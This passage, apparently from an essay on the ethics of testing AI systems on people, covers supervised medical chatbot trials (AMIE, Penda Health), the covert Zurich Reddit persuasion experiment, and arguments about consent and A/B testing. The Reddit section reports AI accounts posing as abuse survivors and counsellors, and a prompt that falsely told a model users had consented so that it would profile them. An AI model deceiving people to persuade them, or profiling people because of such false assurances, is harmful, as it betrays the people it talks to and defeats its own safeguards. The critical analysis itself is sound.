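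The participants also spent little time with the model. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. In the ChatGPT trial, participants averaged about two and a half hours over four weeks, and the heaviest user spent about 13 hours. Outside a trial, someone can exceed that four-week average in a single evening.

Volunteers probably also differ from the people at greatest risk in other ways. A person in crisis is unlikely to sign up for a month of surveys or to complete them. The deactivation trial admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which presumably excluded those who felt they couldn't manage without it.

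Screening out vulnerable people protects them during the trial, and it is the safer choice when researchers can offer little help if something goes wrong. But those people can still use the product after its release, without monitoring or debriefing, and the developer will know least about its effects on them. A trial could instead admit people with moderate symptoms after healthier volunteers had completed it safely, starting with shorter sessions and more frequent checks. Even this would be hard to justify for people in acute danger.

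Researchers can also observe people who have already chosen heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The researchers assigned nobody to use the service, which avoids the ethical problem but leaves the cause uncertain. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover what happened to the people who didn't answer.

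### Consent to becoming attached

Consent protects people partly because they can withdraw it when a test no longer suits them. Attachment weakens this protection, because a participant who has grown fond of the model may stay out of fondness, even though that fondness is a reason to consider leaving. In the relationship-seeking trial, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but enjoyment is poor evidence of safety when the risk is that people will want more of something that doesn't benefit them.

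Telling volunteers at the start that a chatbot may make them attached to it can make the measurements less reliable, because they may watch for the feeling or play it down. Researchers should still describe the risk in general terms before volunteers agree to take part, and they can explain the exact comparison afterwards.

There is a good case that consent was enough here. The participants were adults, the sessions were short and the average effects were modest. Companies already sell chatbots that encourage users to form relationships with them, without ethics review or debriefing, so the trial added little to the risks people already face. It also produced knowledge that could protect many users. The case would be much weaker for a trial that lasted a year or recruited people who already depended on a chatbot.

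Even the short trial could have done more to detect and limit harm with little extra work. Kirk and colleagues asked participants every week how sad they were to stop, so they could have set a stop criterion. For example, a sharp rise in one person's reported sadness could have prompted a call from a researcher or ended the sessions. They took their last measurements on the final day, when sadness was highest, and another survey a month later would have shown whether it faded. Weekly checks suit harms that grow slowly, but when a single bad answer from the AI could injure someone, a qualified person has to watch the conversation as it happens.

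## A medical chatbot tested on patients under live supervision

From April to November 2025, doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, watched 100 patients talk to AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Each patient had already booked an urgent care appointment and talked to AMIE up to five days before it, so the chatbot added to their care without replacing any of it.

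### From simulated patients to real ones

In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) first trained AMIE on simulated patients. One copy of the model played the patient, another played the doctor, and a third, which was given the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance. Each round of training used 11,686 of these conversations, covering 5,230 medical conditions. AMIE was also trained on transcripts of real consultations, but those covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. The simulations couldn't show how AMIE would perform with a real person, because AMIE had written both sides of the conversation.

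The next stage used 20 actors trained to play patients. They acted out 149 cases by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, without being told which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and its lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. A wrong diagnosis could not hurt an actor, and the researchers knew the right answer in every case. But the doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat, and Tu and colleagues warn that actors may describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients do.

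Google then judged AMIE ready for patients, as long as a doctor was watching. In *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) compared this to the way hospitals let trainee doctors talk to consenting patients under close supervision. The hospital trial excluded patients with mental health complaints because the actors in the earlier stage had played no psychiatric cases.

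The tests with actors gave only partial evidence about the system that patients used. The 2024 version of AMIE ran on an older Google model, PaLM 2, while the hospital version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with new instructions. Patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, particularly on trust. The actors were describing invented illnesses and had no private information to protect, whereas fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest.

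### The protections

The hospital's ethics board approved the plan, and the researchers registered it publicly, which makes it harder to change the measures of success after seeing the results. Patients signed an electronic consent form. The invitation explained the risks and stated that refusing would not affect their care. Patients initially received $25 for the session, and the researchers raised the payment to $50 when recruitment was slow.

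Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The researchers then screened them, admitting only adults with a single complaint and excluding anyone who was known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Patients also needed a computer, because the supervision system did not work with phones.

During the chat, a doctor specialising in internal medicine followed the patient's screen over a video call, with the doctor's own camera and microphone off. Seven doctors shared this work. Their training told them to interrupt the session in any of four situations:

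1. They feared that the patient might immediately harm themselves or somebody else.
2. The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
3. They saw a potential for clinical harm in what either side had written.
4. The patient asked to stop.

These were the trial's stop criteria. The third is deliberately broad and relies on the supervisor's medical judgement, because nobody could list every dangerous thing a chatbot might say about a symptom. The fourth lets patients stop without having to show that anything is wrong.

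When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes they had noticed AMIE make. The patient then had their ordinary appointment with a different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary.

The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients, as planned, and reviewed every transcript to check that the supervision was working. They found no reason to change the procedure.

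No single protection worked every time, but each failure mattered less because the other protections were still in place. Two of the 114 patients who started a session wanted help with something the trial excluded, one with pregnancy and the other with mental health, but their records had given a different reason for the visit. Two of the 100 who finished never had the scheduled appointment, one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit and the other because the symptoms had gone. Both later saw their doctor and had come to no harm. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary.

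### Treatment plans that nobody in care saw

AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps to raise with their doctor. It also wrote a full management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers stored this plan without showing it to the patient or the treating clinician.

This is a form of silent running, in which a system produces output under real conditions and researchers score the output without letting it affect anyone's care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes it as a critical phase between developing a tool and testing it in treatment that has received less attention than either. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the leader of the project behind the review wants such trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. Like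 a replay of old ChatGPT conversations, silent running produces answers that no user receives. But AMIE had conducted the whole conversation itself, and the researchers could compare its plan with what a clinician decided for the same patient days later.

Three doctors rated each pair of plans without being told which was AMIE's. Their ratings showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). AMIE didn't give its plans to patients, so the researchers found these weaknesses without the risk that some patients would arrive asking for tests they didn't need.

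The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, which AMIE could not do, and in most cases they had also seen AMIE's conversation with the patient. The raters could also often tell the plans apart. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues present the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked, but that figure counts every case without a guess as incorrect.

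### What AMIE got right

Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. The results cover the 98 patients who had their appointment.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| In the top three | 73 (75%) |
| Anywhere on the list (up to seven) | 88 (90%) |

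These are good results for a chatbot that could not examine anyone. But ten patients read a list that didn't include what they had, and the first suggestion was wrong for 43. AMIE presented the diagnoses as possibilities to discuss, and a doctor's visit followed, so a wrong suggestion had little time to cause harm. The same list would be riskier for someone at home deciding whether to see a doctor.

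The accuracy may also be slightly inflated. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so clinicians judged what the diagnosis was, and many of them had read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. The list may have influenced the clinicians, or these cases may have been easier.

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) acknowledges that the trial can't show whether patients fared better with AMIE than they would have without it, because every patient used it. Google has begun a randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to find out. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the trial, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards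 expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as under way.

### How safe is a trial with no stops?

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, and 3% of those would be about 44 patients.

Even this bound assumes that AMIE was one system throughout. After 50 conversations the chatbot had become slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model that they expected to be only slightly worse. Each version completed about 50 conversations without a stop, so the rate of stops for either one could be as high as 6%. The ten-patient pilot had tested only the first version.

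A count of stops also leaves out three smaller interventions that supervisors made during or after the chat. In one, the supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. None of the three patients came to harm, but without supervision nobody would have asked the extra questions or given the extra advice. Three interventions in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%.

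Two of these three remarks concerned emergencies, which the trial was least able to test because clinic staff had already removed patients who needed emergency care, and none of the participants turned out to need it. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle such a patient in real life has not been studied. For a chatbot that people might consult first, recognising the one person with chest pain who needs to go to hospital immediately may matter more than average accuracy on everyone else.

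Supervision probably changed the patients' behaviour as well. They knew a doctor was reading along, so they may have been more careful and less inclined to argue with AMIE or bring up claims from the internet. The participants also tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. The trial is good evidence that AMIE can talk safely to screened, observed patients with ordinary complaints, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave with anyone else.

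### Advising the clinician instead of the patient

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reduced patients' exposure in a different way. Its tool, AI Consult, communicates only with clinicians. It uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat nearly every condition patients come in with.

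In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

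Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters saw only written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

A later trial by a largely independent team had similar results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 Penda patients for 14 days. Documentation improved again, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated risk of treatment failure was lower with the tool, though not significantly. The trial was too small to detect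 rare harms, and detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

The clinician matters as a filter because some of AI Consult's advice was bad. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Before its 2025 rollout, Penda had checked 100 cases from an earlier version and found nothing unsafe. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but a check of 100 cases can miss a problem that affects a few percent. A clinician reads AI Consult's advice first and can reject it, whereas AMIE's patients read its advice at the same moment as the supervisor.

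A filter can also block good advice. An infant with a fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when the red alerts did not always appear, and Korom and colleagues can't tell whether the clinician saw them.

Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access to it, to find out what it would have advised. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Running a system silently protects patients from its mistakes but also withholds its correct warnings, and no one was reading these alerts in time to act. Penda could not simply have passed on every alert, because about 40% of visits in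 this group ended with an unresolved red alert, but it could have had a doctor check the few that suggested immediate danger to life. At Beth Israel, a doctor was already following the conversation that AMIE used to produce its hidden plans.

The Kenyan studies also handled consent differently. In the first, the ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form because patients received the care they would have had anyway during the rollout. About 22% of eligible visits involved patients who had not agreed to the form. The researchers excluded their data, but these patients still saw clinicians working with or without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues asked each patient for written consent and told them that AI might assist the clinician. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

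### Could a general chatbot be tested this way?

Live supervision is expensive because each conversation takes up a professional's time. The table shows what could be concluded from a test in which no conversation was stopped, assuming each patient takes half an hour of a doctor's time, including the debrief.

| Conversations without a stop | Rate of dangerous conversations still possible | Doctors' time |
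|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 hours |

A large AI company could afford the supervision in the second row of the table for a new model, and perhaps the third, but it could not supervise every conversation after release. A service with 100 million conversations a day, at ten minutes each, would need about two million people working eight-hour shifts. Live supervision is therefore best used after simulations and before a wider release, with a few thousand volunteers and the riskiest topics.

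Supervisors can handle more conversations if they don't have to watch them live. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a version of AMIE interviewed simulated patients but gave no individual medical advice until a doctor had reviewed the case. The reviewing doctors preferred its work to that of clinicians under the same restriction. Brodeur and colleagues describe a chatbot at the health company Alan whose replies must each be rated by a doctor within 15 minutes. The patient may have acted on a reply by then, so holding back advice until a doctor has reviewed it is safer, but only for patients who can wait.

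The stop criteria are harder to transfer to non-medical conversations than the supervision is. Three of the four would make sense in any conversation, since a supervisor needs no medical training to recognise a threat of violence, a distressed user or a request to stop. The exception is the third criterion, which depends on a shared professional understanding of clinical harm. No such understanding exists for advice about a divorce, a business plan or a quarrel with a friend, so two sensible supervisors might disagree about whether to interrupt.

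The criteria also wouldn't reliably catch flattery, which, like attachment, doesn't feel like harm to the user. The AMIE supervisors raised a medical version of this risk, that a chatbot might validate a patient's health anxiety too readily. A developer could write more concrete rules, such as interrupting when the assistant encourages someone to stop a medicine or spend their savings, but a supervisor would still need the freedom to step in for other reasons.

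AMIE's patients also had an appointment within five days with a clinician who could examine them and correct any mistake the supervisor had missed. People who ask a general chatbot for advice usually have no follow-up appointment, so a developer who wanted the same protection would have to arrange one.

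## The covert Reddit experiment and the argument over consent

AMIE's patients knew they were talking to a machine and that a doctor was watching. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment without either protection. They posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a website of discussion forums, and let readers believe people had written them. They wanted to measure how well language models change people's minds outside the laboratory, and they thought telling anyone would spoil the measurement.

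The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes or seriously challenges the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆), so the forum keeps a public record of successful persuasion.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers set out the procedure in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*:

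1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies.
4. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the winning reply, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

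| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments | 18.0% |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained further on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% |
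| Human commenters, for comparison | – | 2.7% |

The AI accounts posted a total of 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is a success rate of 7.7%, less than half the rate the draft reports for two of its three conditions. The draft covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts had answered by then, because the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared. If users who lost interest deleted their posts more often than users who changed their minds, the draft's rates are too high. The researchers did not explain whether they had also dropped missing posts from the human comparison.

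Even 7.7% is nearly three times the human rate. The human figure includes every direct reply, however hasty, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. But the personalised comments also did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful regulars, so hasty replies can't explain the whole difference. A delta is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, because it shows only that someone conceded a point that day.

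Profiling the people who posted, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points over generic replies. If the 478 posts were split evenly across conditions, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points, so the researchers had no real evidence that profiling helped.

The researchers also reported that no user had raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so, since the forum's rules normally restrict such accusations. Reddit had also already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

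### Invented lives and the human check

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, had a language model label the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. In 65%, it supported its argument with personal experience it couldn't have had. Human commenters on the forum usually claim no authority.

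404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes an account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. In a comment on a post about sexual violence against men, the account described what had happened to him at 15. Other accounts posed as a worker at a domestic violence shelter and as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement.

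The researchers said a team member had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. Whoever approved the survivor's story knew it was invented, so that reviewer can't have counted false testimony as a harm. Some extreme opinions also passed the review. The Decoder found an account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, although the researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

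AMIE's supervisors also decided for themselves what counted as harm, but they were doctors with written criteria for stopping a conversation, and their measurements didn't depend on letting it continue. The Zurich reviewers were checking comments they hoped to show were effective. A human check protects people only from what the checker considers harmful, and a reviewer outside the team might have considered more of the comments harmful.

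404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that, in the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, the researchers told the model that these users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented. The researchers presumably included this false assurance because a model might otherwise refuse to profile strangers.

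### What the ethics committee did

The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the experiment was one of four studies in a single application, and the only one that used AI accounts. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the experiment as the team ran it went against the last recommendation.

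But the committee's opinions were only advice, and the researchers went ahead. They described the study as approved in their draft. The forum's moderators also say that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again (CMV Mod Team (2025), *META*).

It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. But the moderators report that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

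### The dispute

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to announce it to the forum. They acknowledged breaking the rules and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In a comment quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" for a realistic test, because people who meet a malicious bot online don't get a warning either.

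The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, that the experiment had taught nobody anything new, and that people came to the forum to talk to other people. They filed a complaint and asked the university to oppose publication. The committee's chair answered that the risks were minimal and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit banned the experiment's remaining accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

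Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later issued a fuller apology. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit improved its automated detection. When Jaidka and Ahmed published their analysis in June 2026, the public still didn't know who the researchers were.

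The harm is hard to measure because nobody followed up with the people who had argued with the bots. Some of it was to the forum rather than to individuals. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. The researchers suffered too, and one wrote of receiving dozens of death threats.

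### When can researchers do without consent?

Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would check that the risk is no greater than that of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth waiving consent. Afterwards, the researchers must tell people as soon as possible what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. A study within a community also needs the agreement of whoever is responsible for that community, as a study in a school needs the school's.

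The Zurich experiment fails the requirement for community agreement because the team never asked the community. Hurst also thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category, though she admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. The researchers planned to tell the forum afterwards, but that is a poor remedy for someone who confided in a fictitious survivor, since they may never read the announcement.

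Whether another method could have answered the question is more open, and the researchers' whole defence depends on it.

### Asking the same question with less deception

OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness using archived posts from the same forum. The models wrote replies, and evaluators rated how persuasive these were compared with the original human replies. As in a replay of old ChatGPT conversations, the person who wrote the post never saw the AI's answer. Researchers can use the test to rank models cheaply and safely, but an evaluator who finds an argument persuasive may not have changed their own mind, and may never have held the poster's opinion.

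Recruited participants can report their own opinions before and after talking to an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Everyone gave informed consent, and three review bodies approved the research. Training and prompting a model to persuade made far more difference than personalising its arguments. The Zurich team had tried to measure the effect of personalisation with a few hundred posts. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

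Studies that obtain consent can still test harmful persuasion and measure what people do as well as what they say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI persuaded participants better than champion debaters did, and it raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned volunteers that the information might be inaccurate, then had models argue for conspiracy theories. Everyone who heard a false argument had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.

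The Zurich researchers could object that all these people were on their guard. Studies with volunteers can test that objection. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued with every participant, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* suggests that people are harder to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. So the researchers were probably right that disclosure changes behaviour, but nobody can assume that it makes people harder to persuade.

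These studies still deceived some people about who was talking, but unlike the Reddit users, their participants had agreed to take part in research. Researchers can even use the consent form to tell participants that something is being held back. In the form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI advisers with hidden motives, the researchers said they would not describe every detail at the start. They revealed the motive at the end.

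An experiment from November 2026 comes closest to what the Zurich team wanted. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not which opinion the chatbot was meant to change.

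Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The rest encountered only a passing remark, and people with more openings were no more persuaded than people with fewer. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

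This result also changes how much we can learn from the Zurich figures. The Reddit experiment took place in a real community, but one where every post's author had asked to hear counterarguments. It provides little evidence about a chatbot that slips opinions into a conversation about a holiday budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the world.

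Only the field experiment could show how bots fared when they competed with human commenters for the attention of people who had chosen the subject themselves and earned nothing by replying. It also tested whether AI accounts could pass as members of an established community for months. Volunteers in a purpose-built forum would know that some members might be bots, which the Zurich team wanted to avoid. Such findings have some value for platforms that must defend themselves against bots. But most of the question about persuasive power could be answered in other ways, and the rest required the community's consent, even if, as the moderators say, its members would have refused.

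### Facebook and the A/B illusion

The Zurich case revived an argument that began with a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users. One group saw fewer of their friends' cheerful posts, and another saw fewer of the gloomy ones. Facebook then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand. When Facebook's researchers and their academic partners published the study in 2014, many people were outraged that a company had tried to affect users' moods without asking. Facebook relied on the terms users accept when they join as consent, and the journal later published a statement of concern about the issue.

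Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and legal scholar, thought that much of this outrage was confused. Facebook already used software to select which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected them. Some researchers feared that friends' good news made people envious and sad, while others feared that friends' bad news lowered their mood. Facebook could have changed the feed for everyone on a hunch, and few would have called it an experiment. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer gave the name "A/B illusion" to people's tendency to object to a randomised comparison of two policies even though they would accept either one if an organisation imposed it on everybody untested.

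Suppose that version A causes an average harm of a per user and version B an average harm of b. If a company gives B to a fraction q of its N users, the total harm is

N × [(1 − q)a + qb]

The test's total harm always lies between Na, the harm if everyone gets A, and Nb, the harm if everyone gets B. The test therefore can't do more harm than giving everyone the worse policy, and afterwards the company knows which policy is worse. Meyer argues that if the company may impose either version without asking, it is hard to see why it must ask before comparing them.

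Meyer and colleagues found evidence of the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it either on their badges or on a poster. People found both options acceptable, but many disapproved of trying each on some patients to see which worked better. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn dispute how general this is. They found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. On their account, most objections to an experiment are objections to something it does to people.

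### Where the argument stops working

Meyer's argument requires each version being compared to be acceptable on its own, and the Zurich experiment doesn't meet that requirement. Nobody would accept a policy of sending fake abuse survivors to argue with every member of a forum, so testing such comments against others can't be acceptable merely because it is a comparison. People weren't complaining about randomisation, and their complaint would have been the same if the team had used the generic condition for every post.

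Deception is therefore a separate wrong. A company that tests two page layouts doesn't lie to anyone, and a user who later learns of the test has lost little. The Reddit users gave time, arguments and sometimes sympathy to a person who didn't exist. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that the Facebook study paled in comparison to the Reddit one, which felt much more personal. Hidden assignment, in which people know about a test but not which version they have, doesn't require this kind of lie.

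Another problem is that companies have more power than the users they test. Meyer's comparison takes the options as fixed, but in practice the company chooses them, decides what to measure and keeps the results. Testing a flattering assistant against a very flattering one may be no worse than imposing either, yet users might have wanted a third version that nobody tested. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025), in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, suspects that companies run many more unethical AI experiments than academics do, with less oversight. Meyer could correctly answer that a company has the same power when it releases a product without testing it, but that is a reason to supervise both experiments and untested releases.

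The formula also uses only averages, while vulnerable users may suffer most of the harm. Facebook assigned people at random, so it could have hidden friends' cheerful posts from someone who was severely depressed. In the Zurich experiment, a man who wrote about sexual violence because he had experienced it was as likely as anyone else to get a reply from an AI posing as a survivor. Releasing a harmful version to everyone would reach more of these people than a test would. But a developer can exclude them from a test or protect them during it, and has no excuse for assigning them at random if it knows they are at particular risk.

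The last objection is that people can't refuse a test they don't know about. They can leave Facebook or ChatGPT, but that means giving up the whole service to avoid one experiment, and people who don't know about the experiment have no reason to leave. An untested release usually offers no choice either. When OpenAI put its flattering model into ChatGPT in April 2025, users could not keep the old one.

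These replies don't refute Meyer's central point about ordinary product tests, that randomising people between two honest, reasonable versions is no worse than giving everyone one of them. But people who hold experiments to a stricter standard than releases can become consistent either by relaxing the standard for experiments, as Meyer recommends, or by raising the standard for releases.

### Public release as an experiment

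Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, takes the second direction. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing a new technology into society is an experiment, because some of its effects become known only through use. Individual consent often can't settle whether such an experiment is acceptable, since a technology also affects people who never chose to use it. He therefore proposes 16 conditions derived from the principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. The table applies seven of these conditions to the Zurich experiment and to the sudden release of an assistant whose behaviour nobody has established.

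| Van de Poel's condition | Zurich experiment | Sudden release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn | Mostly not met, since volunteers could answer much of the question | Not met while replays, simulations and trials remain untried |
| The experimenters scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm | Partly met, with fewer than 2,000 comments | Not met |
| They can and will adapt or stop | Possible, though they ignored advice to follow the forum's rules | Possible, but only after everyone's exposure |
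| Responsibilities are clear | Not met | The company is responsible, but users may not know whom to tell |
| The people affected know about it | Not met until afterwards | They may know of the update but not of its risks |
| They can withdraw | Not met | Often only by giving up the service |
| Vulnerable people are left out or have extra protection | Not met | Not met unless the developer builds in protection |

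The remaining conditions include approval by a democratically legitimate body, a say for the people affected, and a way to reverse or compensate for harm. Van de Poel doesn't require every experiment to meet every condition, and people can reasonably disagree about how much weight each one deserves. Even so, a sudden release by an AI company does worse than the Zurich experiment on scale. It also lacks a comparison group, so the company may learn less from exposing a billion people than it could have learned from a few thousand.

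The comparison with the Reddit experiment favours the companies in some ways. A developer who releases an assistant usually believes it is better than the old one, and users know they are talking to a machine and get something useful from it. The Reddit users got only the arguments they had asked for. A sincere belief that a version is better can justify releasing it only if the developer has taken reasonable steps to check, and that justification weakens as soon as testers report that something seems wrong.

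If a company thinks a behaviour is too risky to test on 1% of its users without their consent, it can hardly defend releasing it to all of them. But the harm an untested release would do doesn't justify every smaller test, because the company can first use methods that expose nobody to the behaviour, or ask for volunteers.

Most tests of an assistant don't need the secrecy that the Zurich team said its persuasion study required. A company can tell users that it is testing a new version, describe the risks that concern it and let them keep the old one, without revealing which version each volunteer has. Patients in drug trials likewise know that they may receive either treatment, and the comparison is still valid. The company learns less about people who decline, so it has reason to keep watching for harm after release and to keep the old version ready.

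## What European and American law requires

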